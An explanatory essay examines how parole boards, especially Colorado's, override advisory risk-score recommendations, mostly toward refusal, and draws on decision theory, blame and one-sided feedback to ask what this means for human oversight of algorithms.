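# One-directional overrides of risk scores: parole boards as a model of human oversight of algorithms

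## How parole boards use risk scores and when they may override them

Parole is the release of a prisoner into supervision before the full sentence has run. Where parole is discretionary, a board decides case by case whether to release an eligible prisoner. The board may first consider release on the parole eligibility date, and the prison must release the person on the mandatory release date whatever the board thinks. Many boards consult a risk score before deciding, which is a number or category that estimates a person's chance of reoffending from recorded facts about them. In some states, a scoring instrument then converts the score into an advisory recommendation to release or refuse. The board may decide against the recommendation, which is called an override. Colorado's statisticians have compared recommendations with decisions for every fiscal year since 2013, which makes parole one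 of the better-documented cases of people supervising an algorithm.

### Who sits on a board, and what they must decide

*Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) reports that 35 American states still have discretionary parole. The governor helps choose the board in all of them except Michigan, where the director of corrections appoints it alone. In 26 states another body, usually the state senate, confirms the governor's choice. Boards range from three members in Alabama to 21 in California, and terms last from two to seven years, mostly with no limit on reappointment. Seventeen states name law enforcement as a qualifying background, and seven reserve at least one seat for it. Wang's group, the Prison Policy Initiative, also tabulates the appointment rules. In Alabama, for instance, the governor picks from five nominees put forward by the lieutenant governor and legislative leaders. The group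 campaigns for more releases, so its reading of boards' motives deserves some caution, but the counts come from statutes that anyone can check.

The Colorado State Board of Parole has nine full-time members on three-year terms. Its *Annual Report* (2025) describes them as serving "at the will of the Governor". The grounds for removal in Section 17-2-201 of the *Colorado Revised Statutes* include incompetency, neglect of duty and a continued failure to use the risk assessment guidelines, but not disagreement with the guidelines.

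Each state has a release standard, the test that an applicant must meet. In 24 of the 35 states, the test is a "reasonable probability" that the person will obey the law, or wording close to it (Wang, 2025, *Parole in Perspective*, part 2). Colorado's version adds that release must be compatible with public safety and the welfare of society (*Colorado Revised Statutes*, Section 17-22.5-404). A risk score covers only part of what Colorado's board members must consider. They must first consider the risk of reoffending, then weigh the totality of the circumstances, for which the statute lists eleven factors, including the victim's statement, the prisoner's conduct, the plan for life outside and the aggravating features of the original crime.

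The statute also does not define "reasonable" as a number. Each member has a release threshold, stated or not, which is the highest estimated risk at which he or she will still grant release. In Wang's most recent figures, state grant rates range from 76% in Wyoming to 4% in South Carolina, though an unknown part of that gap comes from differences in who comes before each board and how states count hearings.

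### From thirteen items to a recommendation

A parole board may receive a risk score without a recommendation. The Parole Board for England and Wales, in its *Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024), tells its panels to look for risk assessments in the prisoner's dossier and use them as a starting point. The panel then considers the person's past behaviour, current attitudes and protective factors, and reaches its own view. The legal test is whether release would cause more than a minimal risk of serious harm to the public at any time in the future. One of the common scores estimates the chance of proven reoffending within one or two years, so the panel has to judge what that score implies about serious harm. Someone who is very likely to shoplift, for example, may be very unlikely to hurt anyone. Professionals who report to the panel give it their own assessments, but no instrument turns the scores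 into a suggested release or refusal, so the panel's decisions cannot be counted as overrides of an algorithm.

Colorado's board does get a recommendation from an instrument. State law (*C.R.S. Section 17-22.5-107*) required the Division of Criminal Justice to build an instrument with a matrix of advisory recommendations, and the board began using it in September 2012. The instrument has thirteen items, eight for risk and five for readiness (Ford, 2025, *Analysis of Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions*). It produces no recommendation for prisoners whom the state labels sex offenders, who come under separate guidelines.

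The risk side starts from the Colorado Actuarial Risk Assessment Scale, or CARAS. "Actuarial" means that researchers followed released prisoners, found which recorded facts went with reoffending and combined those facts into a formula. CARAS relies mostly on things a prisoner cannot change, such as the most serious crime and the number of earlier cases, and it yields a starting level from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Seven further items then adjust the level:

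- A disciplinary conviction for harassing the victim, or for any offence in the most serious prison class during the past year, sends the prisoner to the highest level.
- A conviction in the second class during the past three months adds two levels, and so does any escape or attempted escape.
- An age of 60 or more takes off two levels, and so does a debilitating medical condition that makes reoffending less likely.
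- One level comes off if the board member expects the prisoner to succeed under supervision in the community.
- Prisoners with no recent convictions in the two disciplinary classes get a fraction of a level off for each.

A total below 2 counts as very low risk, and a total of 5 or more as very high.

Readiness is the average of five items. Two come from the Level of Service Inventory, a 54-item assessment of needs such as drug problems, housing and attitudes. The other three are the board member's ratings of the prisoner's progress in programs, progress in treatment and parole plan. An average below 2 means low readiness, and an average of 3 or more means high. The risk and readiness results place the prisoner in one of fifteen cells. In Colorado, "defer" means to refuse parole, and the prisoner then stays in prison until the next hearing or the mandatory release date.

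| Risk | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Release | Release | Defer |
| Medium | Release | Release | Defer |
| High | Release | Defer | Defer |
| Very high | Defer | Defer | Defer |

Suppose a 45-year-old has low readiness, a CARAS level of 3, a clean disciplinary record and no escapes, and the two deductions for his clean record total less than one level. He falls in the low-risk row, and the recommendation is to defer. If the board member also rates him as manageable in the community, that rating deducts one more level, which moves him to the very-low row and changes the recommendation to release.

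In reading any override figure, it matters that four of the thirteen items are the member's own ratings, because a member who overrides may be departing from a recommendation that he or she helped to produce. The state must revalidate CARAS, the risk score inside the matrix, at least every five years. The version in use has an AUC of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen released prisoner who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not about three times in four. The matrix itself was not derived statistically. A state commission chose the recommendation for each cell as a matter of policy, and Ford cautions that departing from it does not mean a member has performed badly. He also lists factors that members consider but the instrument omits, including how a person did on earlier probation and how severe any prison misconduct was. A project to add such factors has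 been suspended since May 2021.

### Agreement, cautious overrides and lenient overrides

The electronic hearing record shows the member the recommendation, the prisoner's place in the matrix, and the rating on every item. The member may depart from the recommendation in any case and in either direction, but must record a reason. In a regular hearing, one member normally interviews the prisoner and decides, a second reviews the decision, and a third joins if they disagree. Cases involving violence must go to the full board, where at least four members must agree, and a member may refer any other case to the full board. Some states use presumptive parole to limit the board's freedom to refuse, requiring it to release an eligible prisoner unless it establishes a permitted reason not to.

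Two possible recommendations and two possible decisions make four outcomes.

| | Board releases | Board refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation: release** | Agreement | Cautious override |
| **Recommendation: defer** | Lenient override | Agreement |

A cautious override keeps someone in prison despite the instrument's recommendation to release them, and a lenient override releases someone despite a recommendation to hold them. In his tables, Ford names each departure after the recommendation the board rejected, so his "release departure" is a cautious override.

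Cautious and lenient override rates need different denominators, because a board can make a cautious override only when the instrument recommends release and a lenient one only when it recommends deferral. Suppose an instrument recommends release for 100 people and deferral for 20, and the board overrides ten recommendations of each kind. The counts are equal, but the board has rejected 10% of the release recommendations and 50% of the deferral recommendations. Override asymmetry means a difference between the cautious and lenient rates calculated this way.

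### Two ways to be wrong

A board can release someone who goes on to reoffend or hold someone who would not have. The published reoffending rates for CARAS show why no rule based on the score avoids both errors. Within five years of release, 14.7% of people in the very-low category had reoffended, 28.1% in the low, 42.5% in the medium, 63.2% in the high and 77.8% in the very high. At those rates, about 15 of every 100 people released from the lowest category will reoffend, and about 22 of every 100 held from the highest would not have. "Reoffended" here covers any arrest, any felony filing and any technical violation, which is a breach of parole conditions that does not amount to a new crime. The rates therefore overstate how many people committed crimes that a court would recognise.

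The risk threshold for release depends on how bad it is to release someone who reoffends compared with holding someone who would not have. If *R* is the harm of the first error, *H* is the harm of the second and *p* is the prisoner's chance of reoffending, then releasing has an expected harm of *p* × *R* and holding has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Release therefore does less harm when *p* is below *H* / (*R* + *H*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a board that used CARAS alone would release prisoners in the three lowest risk categories. If a wrongful release is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and the board would release only those in the very-low category. Two board members who agree on a prisoner's risk can still disagree about release because they weigh the errors differently.

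They may also misjudge the risk itself. The Parole Board guidance for England and Wales warns that clinicians who rely on their own judgement tend to overestimate it, both because rare events are hard to predict and because clinicians tend to err on the side of caution when the feared outcome is devastating.

### Why this is human oversight of an algorithm

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output, and Colorado's instrument is simple enough to work through by hand. Human oversight means that a person can accept or reject the output, makes the final decision and answers for it. Colorado's arrangement fits this definition because the instrument is only advisory and the board members make the decision. They record their reasons for departing from it, the state reports their decisions to the legislature every year in aggregate, and the governor who appointed them can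 decline to reappoint them. The public sees less, since Wang lists Colorado among the states that publish neither individual decisions nor the reasons for denying parole.

The Colorado Revised Statutes include the state legislature's findings that actuarial tools predict reoffending significantly better than professional judgement alone, and that combining the two gives the best outcomes. The legislature used the first finding to justify the score and the second to justify letting people override it. The second justification holds only if the overrides improve decisions.

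At regular hearings in the year to June 2023, Colorado's parole board members rejected nearly half of the recommendations to release and about a tenth of the recommendations to defer. When officials override a score mostly in one direction, are they correcting its mistakes or mainly adding punishment and protecting themselves from blame? What does the answer imply for people now supposed to oversee AI systems?

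## Error correction and value injection: two accounts of what an override adds

A board member may know something about a prisoner's risk that the instrument leaves out, and refuse parole when the instrument recommends release. Her override is error correction if that knowledge improves the prediction. She may also accept the risk estimate but refuse parole because she thinks the crime deserves more years in prison or because the victim's family objects. That override is value injection, since it serves an aim other than prediction. Colorado law allows both, because it treats members' judgement as a supplement to the score and also has them weigh the crime and the victim's statement.

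### The broken leg

The classic case for letting people override a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. He argued in a 1954 book that formulas usually predict behaviour at least as well as trained professionals do, but he allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic field. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that he won't go, but the formula omits it because very few people in the data had just broken a leg.

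Parole boards can face similar cases. A prisoner with a low score might have written letters last week threatening to kill his former wife, or a stroke might have left a high-scoring prisoner unable to walk. Colorado's instrument already counts a few such facts, including escapes and debilitating illness. A board member's own knowledge helps only with facts that the instrument's designers left out.

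Officials often justify overrides more loosely. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency that advises prisons and parole authorities, notes that researchers build instruments from data on groups, while boards make predictions about individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar point in the 1940s, arguing that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, reply that doctors routinely apply the results of vaccine trials to individual patients. They add that an expert who claims to judge one person by intuition still defends the judgement by citing experience with similar people. On their view, a board member should not depart from the score just because the prisoner is an individual.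 The member needs a particular fact that makes the prisoner's risk different from that of others with the same score.

Extra information also does not guarantee a better prediction. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by John Carroll and others of Pennsylvania's parole process in 1977 and 1978. Interviewers met each prisoner, had his criminal record, and rated his prospects under supervision and his risk of future crime. After a year, none of their ratings predicted who had failed on parole, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula with three items (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is still weak. The board had released about 85% of the applicants, so the follow-up could not test whether the interviewers had been right about the rest. Dawes and colleagues concede that possibility but object that critics have to invent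 a new excuse of this kind for every field in which formulas win. The general result held up in a 2006 review by Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues of 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, where statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous set of studies.

People who are allowed to adjust a formula also tend to see too many exceptions to it. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues recount, participants had to pick past winners of a baseball award, and the researchers told them that a simple rule based on team standings was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

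Dawes and colleagues therefore recommend that people put their knowledge into the model instead of correcting its output case by case. If a fact comes up often, statisticians can add it and test whether it predicts anything. So the broken-leg argument supports only rare overrides, whereas Colorado's parole board members reject nearly half of the release recommendations at regular hearings. Still, a fact may be missing from an instrument for administrative reasons rather than because it is rare. In Colorado, for instance, members may keep encountering the same gaps while the project to add factors to their instrument remains suspended.

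### Payoffs that the score leaves out

Economists call something an "omitted payoff" if it matters to the decision-maker but is not part of the outcome the algorithm predicts. In parole, where the score predicts only reoffending, the omitted payoffs include deserved punishment, victims' wishes and public confidence in the courts.

The earlier threshold formula, *H* / (*R* + *H*), can include such a payoff. *R* is the harm of a wrongful release, *H* is the harm of a wrongful refusal, and *p* is the person's chance of reoffending. If *D* is the harm that a member sees in ending the punishment early, whether or not the person reoffends, the expected harm of release is *p* × *R* + *D*. The member will then release only if *p* is below (*H* − *D*) / (*R* + *H*).

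Suppose *R* and *H* both equal 1. The threshold is 50% when *D* is 0 and 20% when *D* is 0.6. A member who gives no weight to punishment but thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal would also have a threshold of 20%. If all their cases involved the same crime, nobody could tell these two members apart by their decisions. Their decisions would differ across crimes, because *D* grows with the seriousness of the crime. Once *D* reaches 1, the member who weighs punishment refuses everyone convicted of that crime, however safe they are.

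Omitted payoffs can also favour release, in which case *D* is negative. The legal scholar Bell (2018), in *A Reparative Approach to Parole-Release Decisions*, works out what four theories of punishment would have a parole board look for:

- Retributive theory holds that people deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes. It could favour early release for someone who has suffered unusually in prison, or who has changed so deeply that he no longer stands behind what he did.
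- Communicative theory treats punishment as a message of condemnation, so the board would ask whether the prisoner has understood why the crime was wrong.
- Deterrence theory justifies punishment by the crime it prevents. One version weighs all the costs and benefits of keeping the person in prison, and a narrower version looks only at his chance of committing another crime.
- Rehabilitation theory has the board look for the moment when more time in prison would no longer improve the person.

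A risk score addresses only the narrow version of deterrence. It may be incomplete even for that purpose, because a score that predicts any new arrest does not distinguish shoplifting from killing. A board member who denies a man parole because his next crime, though unlikely, would be terrible is still trying to prevent crime. Her override adds both a different forecast and a view about severity, so it does not fit neatly under either error correction or value injection.

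Some overrides add neither information nor a defensible aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask whether bail judges' overrides contribute private information or bring back human biases and mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct before trial, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. An override's failure to improve prediction therefore does not prove that the official was pursuing other values, since the official may have misjudged the risk.

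### One override count, several possible boards

Suppose a score recommends release for 1,000 people whose true average rearrest risk is 20%. If the board released them all, the police would rearrest 200. The board instead refuses 450, a cautious override rate of 45%.

Suppose the refused group would have had a rearrest rate of 35%. That group contains about 157 of the 200 people who would be rearrested, which leaves about 43 among the 550 released, or 7.7%. In this case, the board has found differences in risk among people who were scored alike. If the board instead chose on grounds unrelated to risk, both groups would have a rate of 20%, and the 450 refusals would not have lowered the rate among those released. A board could even refuse the safer people, if it refused parole to punish crimes whose perpetrators seldom reoffend. If the rate among the refused were 15%, the rate among the released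 would rise to 24.1%.

The table totals the harm in each case, counting one unit for each person held who would not have been rearrested. The last two columns give different weights to releasing someone who is later rearrested.

| Whom the board refuses | Rearrest rate, refused | Rearrest rate, released | Harm if both errors are equally bad | Harm if a wrongful release is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
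| Nobody | none refused | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| 450 higher-risk people | 35% | 7.7% | 335 | 463 |
| 450 people chosen without regard to risk | 20% | 20% | 470 | 800 |
| 450 lower-risk people | 15% | 24.1% | 515 | 913 |

Each of the last three rows has 450 overrides, so a reader cannot tell from the count which kind of board made them. The table also shows that good information is not enough to make overrides worthwhile. If the two errors are equally bad, the well-informed board does more harm than a board that follows every recommendation, because 65% of the people it holds would have stayed out of trouble. Its refusals are worthwhile only to someone who thinks a wrongful release is considerably worse than a wrongful refusal. A board can therefore have better information than the score provides and still be applying its own value judgement about acceptable risk.

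Counts are more informative when the board states its threshold. If it refuses only people whose risk is above 50%, then 450 refusals imply at least 225 future rearrests, but the whole group has only 200. Correcting the score's errors at that threshold could not produce so many refusals, so the members must have a lower threshold, another aim, or a mistaken view of the risk.

### How honest correction could lean towards refusal

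A board that cares only about accurate prediction could produce the same override asymmetry as a harsh one, if the facts missing from the score are mostly bad news. Suppose the score recommends release for 1,000 people with an average risk of 20%, and a board member refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%. She learns something about 100 of them, such as a credible threat, that raises their risk to 65%. The average for the other 900 must then fall to 15%, so she refuses the 100 and releases the 900. Suppose the score also recommends deferral for 200 people with an average risk of 70%, and she learns equally bad news about 20 of them, which raises their risk to 88%. The average for the other 180 falls to 68%, which is still too high for release. Her cautious override rate is 10% and her lenient rate is zero, although she has no interest in punishment and applied the same threshold to everyone.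 The bad news is rare but raises a person's risk enough to change the decision, whereas finding no threat or hidden violence lowers it too little to do so.

Whether the facts missing from risk scores are mostly bad is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Scores draw heavily on convictions and prison misconduct, so they already include much of the bad news. Wang argues that they miss how an applicant has grown, changed and prepared for release. If she is right, boards that were only correcting errors should make many lenient overrides. But Colorado's instrument leaves out the severity of prison misconduct and a history of failure on probation, and it already includes old age and serious illness, two of the best reasons to release someone with a bad record. The asymmetry in overrides is therefore not enough to show whether boards are correcting errors or injecting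 values.

Value injection, too, can favour release as well as refusal. An official who thinks a prisoner has served enough, or who gives weight to abuse he suffered as a child, would override the score in his favour. Values explain a lean towards refusal only if the officials' aims that the score leaves out are mostly punitive or self-protective.

### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

The two accounts lead to different expectations about who gets refused, why, and what happens afterwards.

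| Evidence | Expected under error correction | Expected under value injection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk among people with the same score | The refused have a higher true risk than the released | No difference, or a lower risk among the refused |
| Results of lenient overrides | Fewer rearrests than the score predicts | No consistent gap from the score |
| Facts that go with refusal | Facts that still predict rearrest once the score is known | Seriousness of the crime or a victim's objection, even where these predict nothing |
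| A better score | Overrides fall when statisticians add the missing facts | Overrides continue |
| Later hearings | Refusals stop when the facts about risk change | Refusals continue for the same reason, because the crime does not change |
| Public anger about an unrelated crime | No change | More refusals |

The comparison in the top row is the most direct test and the hardest to run, because nobody can observe whether a person kept in prison would have reoffended if released. Researchers can check lenient overrides more easily, since those people are released, but there are few such overrides.

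Recorded reasons are some help in telling whether an override corrects an error or injects a value. Montana publishes its reasons for denial, and Wang found many entries that cited the nature or severity of the offence, or said that parole would diminish its seriousness. More time served will not change those facts. But the wording is boilerplate, and a board member who doubted that a prisoner was safe to release could have given the same reason.

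Murder cases show how easy it is to read too much into outcomes. According to Bell, 2.6% of people released in California after a murder conviction returned to prison, compared with 44.6% of all people released. Boards nevertheless grant parole in murder cases much less often than in others. She takes this as a sign that prevention cannot be the board's only concern, and it is fair evidence. But a very strict board chose which people convicted of murder to release, and those it refused may have been more dangerous. A member may also think that even a small chance of another killing outweighs a large chance of another theft.

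### Should the overseer add values at all?

The plainest defence of value injection is that the law often demands it. Wang finds that all 35 states with discretionary parole require the board to consider the seriousness of the crime, the criminal history or both. Six of them (Alaska, Missouri, Montana, New York, Rhode Island and Tennessee) have the board consider whether release would make the crime seem less serious or undermine respect for the law. A New York member who refuses a low-risk applicant on that ground is applying the law. Statistical work on parole should be read with these legal duties in mind. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) sets out to measure what it calls the costs of "non-risk-based decision-making" by New York's board, but its estimate does not settle whether the board's other aims justify those costs. Bail is different because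 American bail law often confines judges to the risk of misconduct before trial, and a judge bound by such a law breaks it by detaining a defendant as punishment.

Another argument is that when a judge imposes a maximum sentence and leaves the release date open, somebody else has to decide how much of it the person will serve. *The Future of Parole Release* (2017) therefore treats the parole decision as a sentencing decision, which determines the severity of punishment and deserves the same care as a judge's. A risk score is a poor substitute for that judgement. As *Punishing Risk* (2018) points out, the creators of actuarial tools explicitly warn that they did not design them to determine sentence length. That warning applies less to a tool like Colorado's, which the state built for release decisions.

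Even a board that cared only about prevention would need a value judgment about how much risk is too much, because a risk score cannot provide one. Ball (2011), in *Normative elements of parole risk*, accepts this but argues that the board should not make that judgment. Its members may be experts at judging risk, he says, but they have no expertise in how much society should give up to reduce it. California's rules required them to consider whether a prisoner posed an unreasonable risk, but did not direct them to weigh the drawbacks of keeping him in prison or the benefits of releasing him. This amounts to setting *H* to zero in the threshold formula, which makes the threshold zero as well, so any risk justifies refusal. Ball found one exception, a law allowing medical parole for permanently incapacitated prisoners. Its sponsor said he would rather keep 100 teachers employed than spend millions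 of dollars imprisoning ten such people.

One objection to value injection is that the judge has already sentenced the prisoner for his crime. Wang calls refusing parole on the basis of the original offence "a second sentence". In her view, a judge who allows for parole has left the timing of release to depend on later factors, such as treatment, conduct and release plans. *Evaluation as the Proper Function of the Parole Board* (2013) recounts that New York's courts have said the board must not resentence people according to personal judgement. The principle has had limited effect. Prisoners lost a federal case alleging that the board under Governor George Pataki had an unofficial policy of refusing parole to people convicted of the gravest violent felonies solely because of the violence of the crime.

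The objection also has a constitutional side. The US Supreme Court held in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum punishment. Ball (2009), in *Heinous, Atrocious, and Cruel*, observes that scholars debating the rule had ignored parole boards. A board that finds a crime especially cruel can keep someone in prison years longer, without a jury and on a weaker standard of proof, although it cannot exceed the maximum already imposed. The strength of the second-sentence objection depends on what the judge decided. In Hawaii it applies only weakly to minimum terms, because the paroling authority sets those itself.

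A more serious problem is that members may express their values as estimates of risk. California requires its board to grant parole unless the person poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. The courts have barred refusals that rest solely on the old crime, but the board may still cite it if it finds a "rational nexus" with the prisoner's present state of mind. Bell, who read transcripts of hearings for people sentenced to life as juveniles, describes long questioning about decades-old crimes and repeated demands for remorse. In one case the board refused a man with a low-risk score and a nearly perfect disciplinary record, remarking that he had joined no programmes and that it did not like his attitude of simply serving the time he owed. His lack of programmes might bear on risk, but his attitude sounds more like a failure to repent. If the board records that attitude as dangerousness,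 the record contains only a finding about risk, so neither he nor a court can easily challenge the moral judgement behind it, and the legislature cannot correct it.

Scholars have proposed several ways to bring these judgements into the open. Slobogin (2021) would have the sentence range reflect what the offender deserves and an expert parole board decide within that range on grounds of prevention alone. A range with a firm upper limit would also prevent an outcome that Bell finds perverse. Two equally guilty 18-year-olds receive seven years to life. One impresses the board and leaves at 25, while the other keeps breaking minor rules that the board associates with reoffending and dies in prison at 68. Ball explores two incompatible schemes, partly to show how hard it is to separate risk from desert. In one, the legislature sets population or percentage targets that force the board to compare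 prisoners. In the other, a jury decides whether each release is a risk worth taking.

Bell doubts that officials can put aside their moral reactions when the stakes are so high, and she would rather give those reactions a structured place. Under her proposal, the prisoner, the victim if willing, and others affected by the crime meet at the start of the sentence and agree on specific, measurable conditions for release. The board later checks whether the prisoner has met them, so the moral judgement comes first and in terms he can act on. Her plan gives risk scores little role, which many legislatures would not accept, but Slobogin's division and Ball's targets share its main advantage. In each, someone with authority states the values before the individual case arises, so an override can be judged against them.

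These arguments defend aims that an official could state in the record. They do not cover a board member who refuses parole to protect her own position. Self-protection also counts as value injection, since it has nothing to do with the prisoner's risk, but none of the theories of punishment that Bell reviews includes it, and a member is unlikely to record it as her reason.

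## Blame and one-sided feedback as causes of caution

An official makes a defensive decision when she chooses an option to protect herself from blame rather than because she thinks it is best for the people affected. Parole board members have good reason to fear blame. In December 2010 Dominic Cinelli, whom the Massachusetts board had voted unanimously to parole, killed a police officer during a robbery. According to The Marshall Project's *Life Without Parole* (2015), Governor Deval Patrick privately assured the members that they had done nothing wrong, and his investigators eventually blamed poor supervision by Cinelli's parole officer. Patrick asked the whole board to resign anyway. The release rate was 42% in the year before the killing and 26% in the year after. The new members all knew what had happened to their predecessors, but they may also have been stricter people, so we can't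 tell how much of the fall was due to fear.

### The official's own threshold

An official who thinks only of herself can apply the earlier threshold formula, *H* / (*R* + *H*), to the harm she would suffer instead of the harm to others. Let *B* be the harm to her when a release fails, and *d* the harm to her when she refuses someone who would not have reoffended. She then releases a prisoner only when his risk is at or below *d* / (*B* + *d*).

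If *B* is 9 and *d* is 1, her threshold is 10%. When an instrument recommends release, she can point to the recommendation if the release goes wrong. If that cuts *B* to 3, her threshold rises to 25%, although her estimate of the prisoner's risk has not changed.

In the threshold that counts everyone affected, *R* is mainly the harm to new victims. *H* includes the prisoner's lost years, his family's loss and the cost of imprisoning him. The Marshall Project says this cost doubles on average once a prisoner reaches 55. Suppose *R* is twice *H*, so the threshold is 33%. The table applies the three thresholds to 100 prisoners who each have a 15% risk, close to the reoffending rate in the very-low category of Colorado's risk score. If the board released them all, 15 would fail and 85 would not.

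| Who bears the costs | Failed release | Needless refusal | Threshold | Cost of releasing all 100 | Cost of refusing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official with no recommendation to point to | 9 | 1 | 10% | 135 | 85 |
| Official following a release recommendation | 3 | 1 | 25% | 45 | 85 |
| Prisoners and the public | 2 | 1 | 33% | 30 | 85 |

The units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row. The official with no recommendation refuses all 100 people, although prisoners and the public would be better off if she released them.

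Blame makes an official too cautious only when *B* / *d* is larger than *R* / *H*. If the two ratios are equal, her threshold is the same as the public's, and she can protect herself and still make the right decisions. A state could correct excess caution by blaming officials less for reasonable releases or by holding them to account for needless refusals.

*B* is also an average over very different failures. A missed appointment or a shoplifting arrest probably does the official no harm. If one failure in 100 makes the news and does her 900 units of harm, and the rest do none, *B* is still 9. A self-protective official therefore cares less about whether a prisoner will reoffend than whether his reoffending would cause a scandal, which depends partly on his original crime. The Marshall Project cites a Stanford study of 860 people paroled in California after murder convictions, of whom five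 returned to prison for new felonies, none of them murders. At that rate of 0.6%, an official who thought only of herself would refuse parole if *B* were more than about 171 times *d*. One killing by a paroled murderer might well do her that much harm. But as with Bell's figures for murder cases, strict selection and the wish to punish could also explain the refusals.

### Why a needless refusal costs so little

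Reynaldo Rodriguez pleaded guilty to second-degree murder in Michigan in 1977, after killing a man in a family feud. The Marshall Project found a scoring matrix in his file with a suggested term of 14 years. The parole board first heard his case after 17 years. He had a letter of support from his sentencing judge and a good prognosis from a prison psychologist, but the board refused parole, citing the nature of the crime. It considered him only once more in the next two decades. Declining to consider a case did not count as a decision, so the board did not have to give him a reason. If Rodriguez would have lived quietly after release, he had no way to prove it, and reporters had no event to write about.

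*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes the same imbalance in other jobs. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. A manager who turns down a good applicant never sees the work the applicant would have done.

Later events rarely count against a refusal either. If a prisoner commits a crime after serving his full sentence, the board can say that it was right to refuse him, and if he stays out of trouble, it can say that the extra years did him good. Still, *d* cannot be zero for most officials, because the threshold would then be zero and they would refuse everyone who posed any risk. It stays above zero because prisons fill up, families complain, and many officials dislike keeping people locked up needlessly.

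### Learning only from releases

A parole board member learns how a decision turned out only if she released the prisoner. This one-sided feedback can keep a member who starts out too cautious from learning from experience.

Suppose a parole official releases anyone whose risk she puts at 25% or less. She believes that prisoners with no family outside have a 40% risk, but the true figure is 15%. She believes that prisoners with a job waiting have a 15% risk, but the true figure is 40%. She releases 50 people who have jobs waiting, about 20 of them fail, and she revises her estimate. She refuses everyone without family, so she never sees evidence against her other belief. Her two errors were equally large, but she corrects only the one that led her to release people. This can happen even if she has no fear of blame and weighs both kinds of error as the public would.

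Learning theorists call this kind of problem "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a puzzle that Helmbold and colleagues set in the 1990s about spotting bad apples in a packaging plant. A learner looks at the apples one by one and decides whether to taste each, but can only find out if an apple is good by tasting it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) gives a formal version in which the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and gets no feedback after predicting 0. The problem counts as learnable if the learner's error rate falls towards zero as the number of items grows.

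Helmbold and colleagues also worked out a limit on how much the missing feedback costs, which *Apple Tasting* (2023) restates. In parole terms, take a learning method that would make at most *M*₊ failed releases and *M*₋ needless refusals if it could see the outcome of every case. They convert it into a method that works with one-sided feedback, and whose expected number of mistakes over *T* cases is at most

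*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

If *M*₊ and *M*₋ are both 10, the original method makes at most 20 mistakes, however many cases it handles. The converted method makes at most 210 mistakes over 1,000 cases and 2,010 over 100,000. This limit falls from 21% of cases to 2%, so the method does learn, but slowly. Only the part of the limit that covers needless refusals grows with the number of cases, because the learner gets no feedback on those mistakes.

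The method learns only because it sometimes acts against its own prediction. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms, which tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise have skipped. A parole board would learn a great deal by releasing a few randomly chosen people it had meant to refuse, but few legislatures would allow it.

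Boards do have weaker substitutes for the missing outcomes. A member can watch how a more lenient colleague's releases turn out, or follow up people who leave prison on their mandatory release date, though by then they are older and may face different supervision. She can also check published reoffending rates for each score category. But if she refuses a certain kind of prisoner because she distrusts the score, she never finds out whether her distrust was justified. Researchers who study her decisions lack the same outcomes, a measurement problem known as selective labels.

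These mathematical results concern algorithms, and board members may be quicker or slower to change their minds. But boards also don't learn how the people they keep in prison would have behaved if released. Blame makes this problem worse because it lowers the level of risk a board will accept, leaving fewer releases to learn from.

### When departing from advice has its own cost

The discussion so far has assumed that the official faces the same consequences whatever the instrument recommends, except when a recommendation to release shields her. McLaughlin and Spiess study decision-makers who suffer more for a mistake if they made it against advice. They call these decision-makers' preferences "recommendation-dependent" because the advice changes what they want to do as well as what they believe.

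In their main model, she bears an extra cost *y* if she releases someone against advice and he fails. She bears an extra cost *x* if she refuses someone against advice and he would have succeeded. In the notation used here, her thresholds become:

- (*d* + *x*) / (*B* + *d* + *x*) when the instrument recommends release
- *d* / (*B* + *d* + *y*) when it recommends refusal

She compares these thresholds with her estimate of the risk after taking the recommendation into account. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat cost *f* for any departure, mistaken or not. Having to write down a reason, as Colorado's members must, is a cost of this kind. The thresholds then become (*d* + *f*) / (*B* + *d*) and (*d* − *f*) / (*B* + *d*). In the table, *B* stays at 9 and *d* at 1.

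| Cost of departing from advice | Threshold when advised to release | Threshold when advised to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Extra blame for failed releases only (*y* = 10) | 10% | 5% |
| Extra blame for both mistakes (*x* = 2, *y* = 10) | 25% | 5% |
| Flat cost for any departure (*f* = 0.5) | 15% | 5% |

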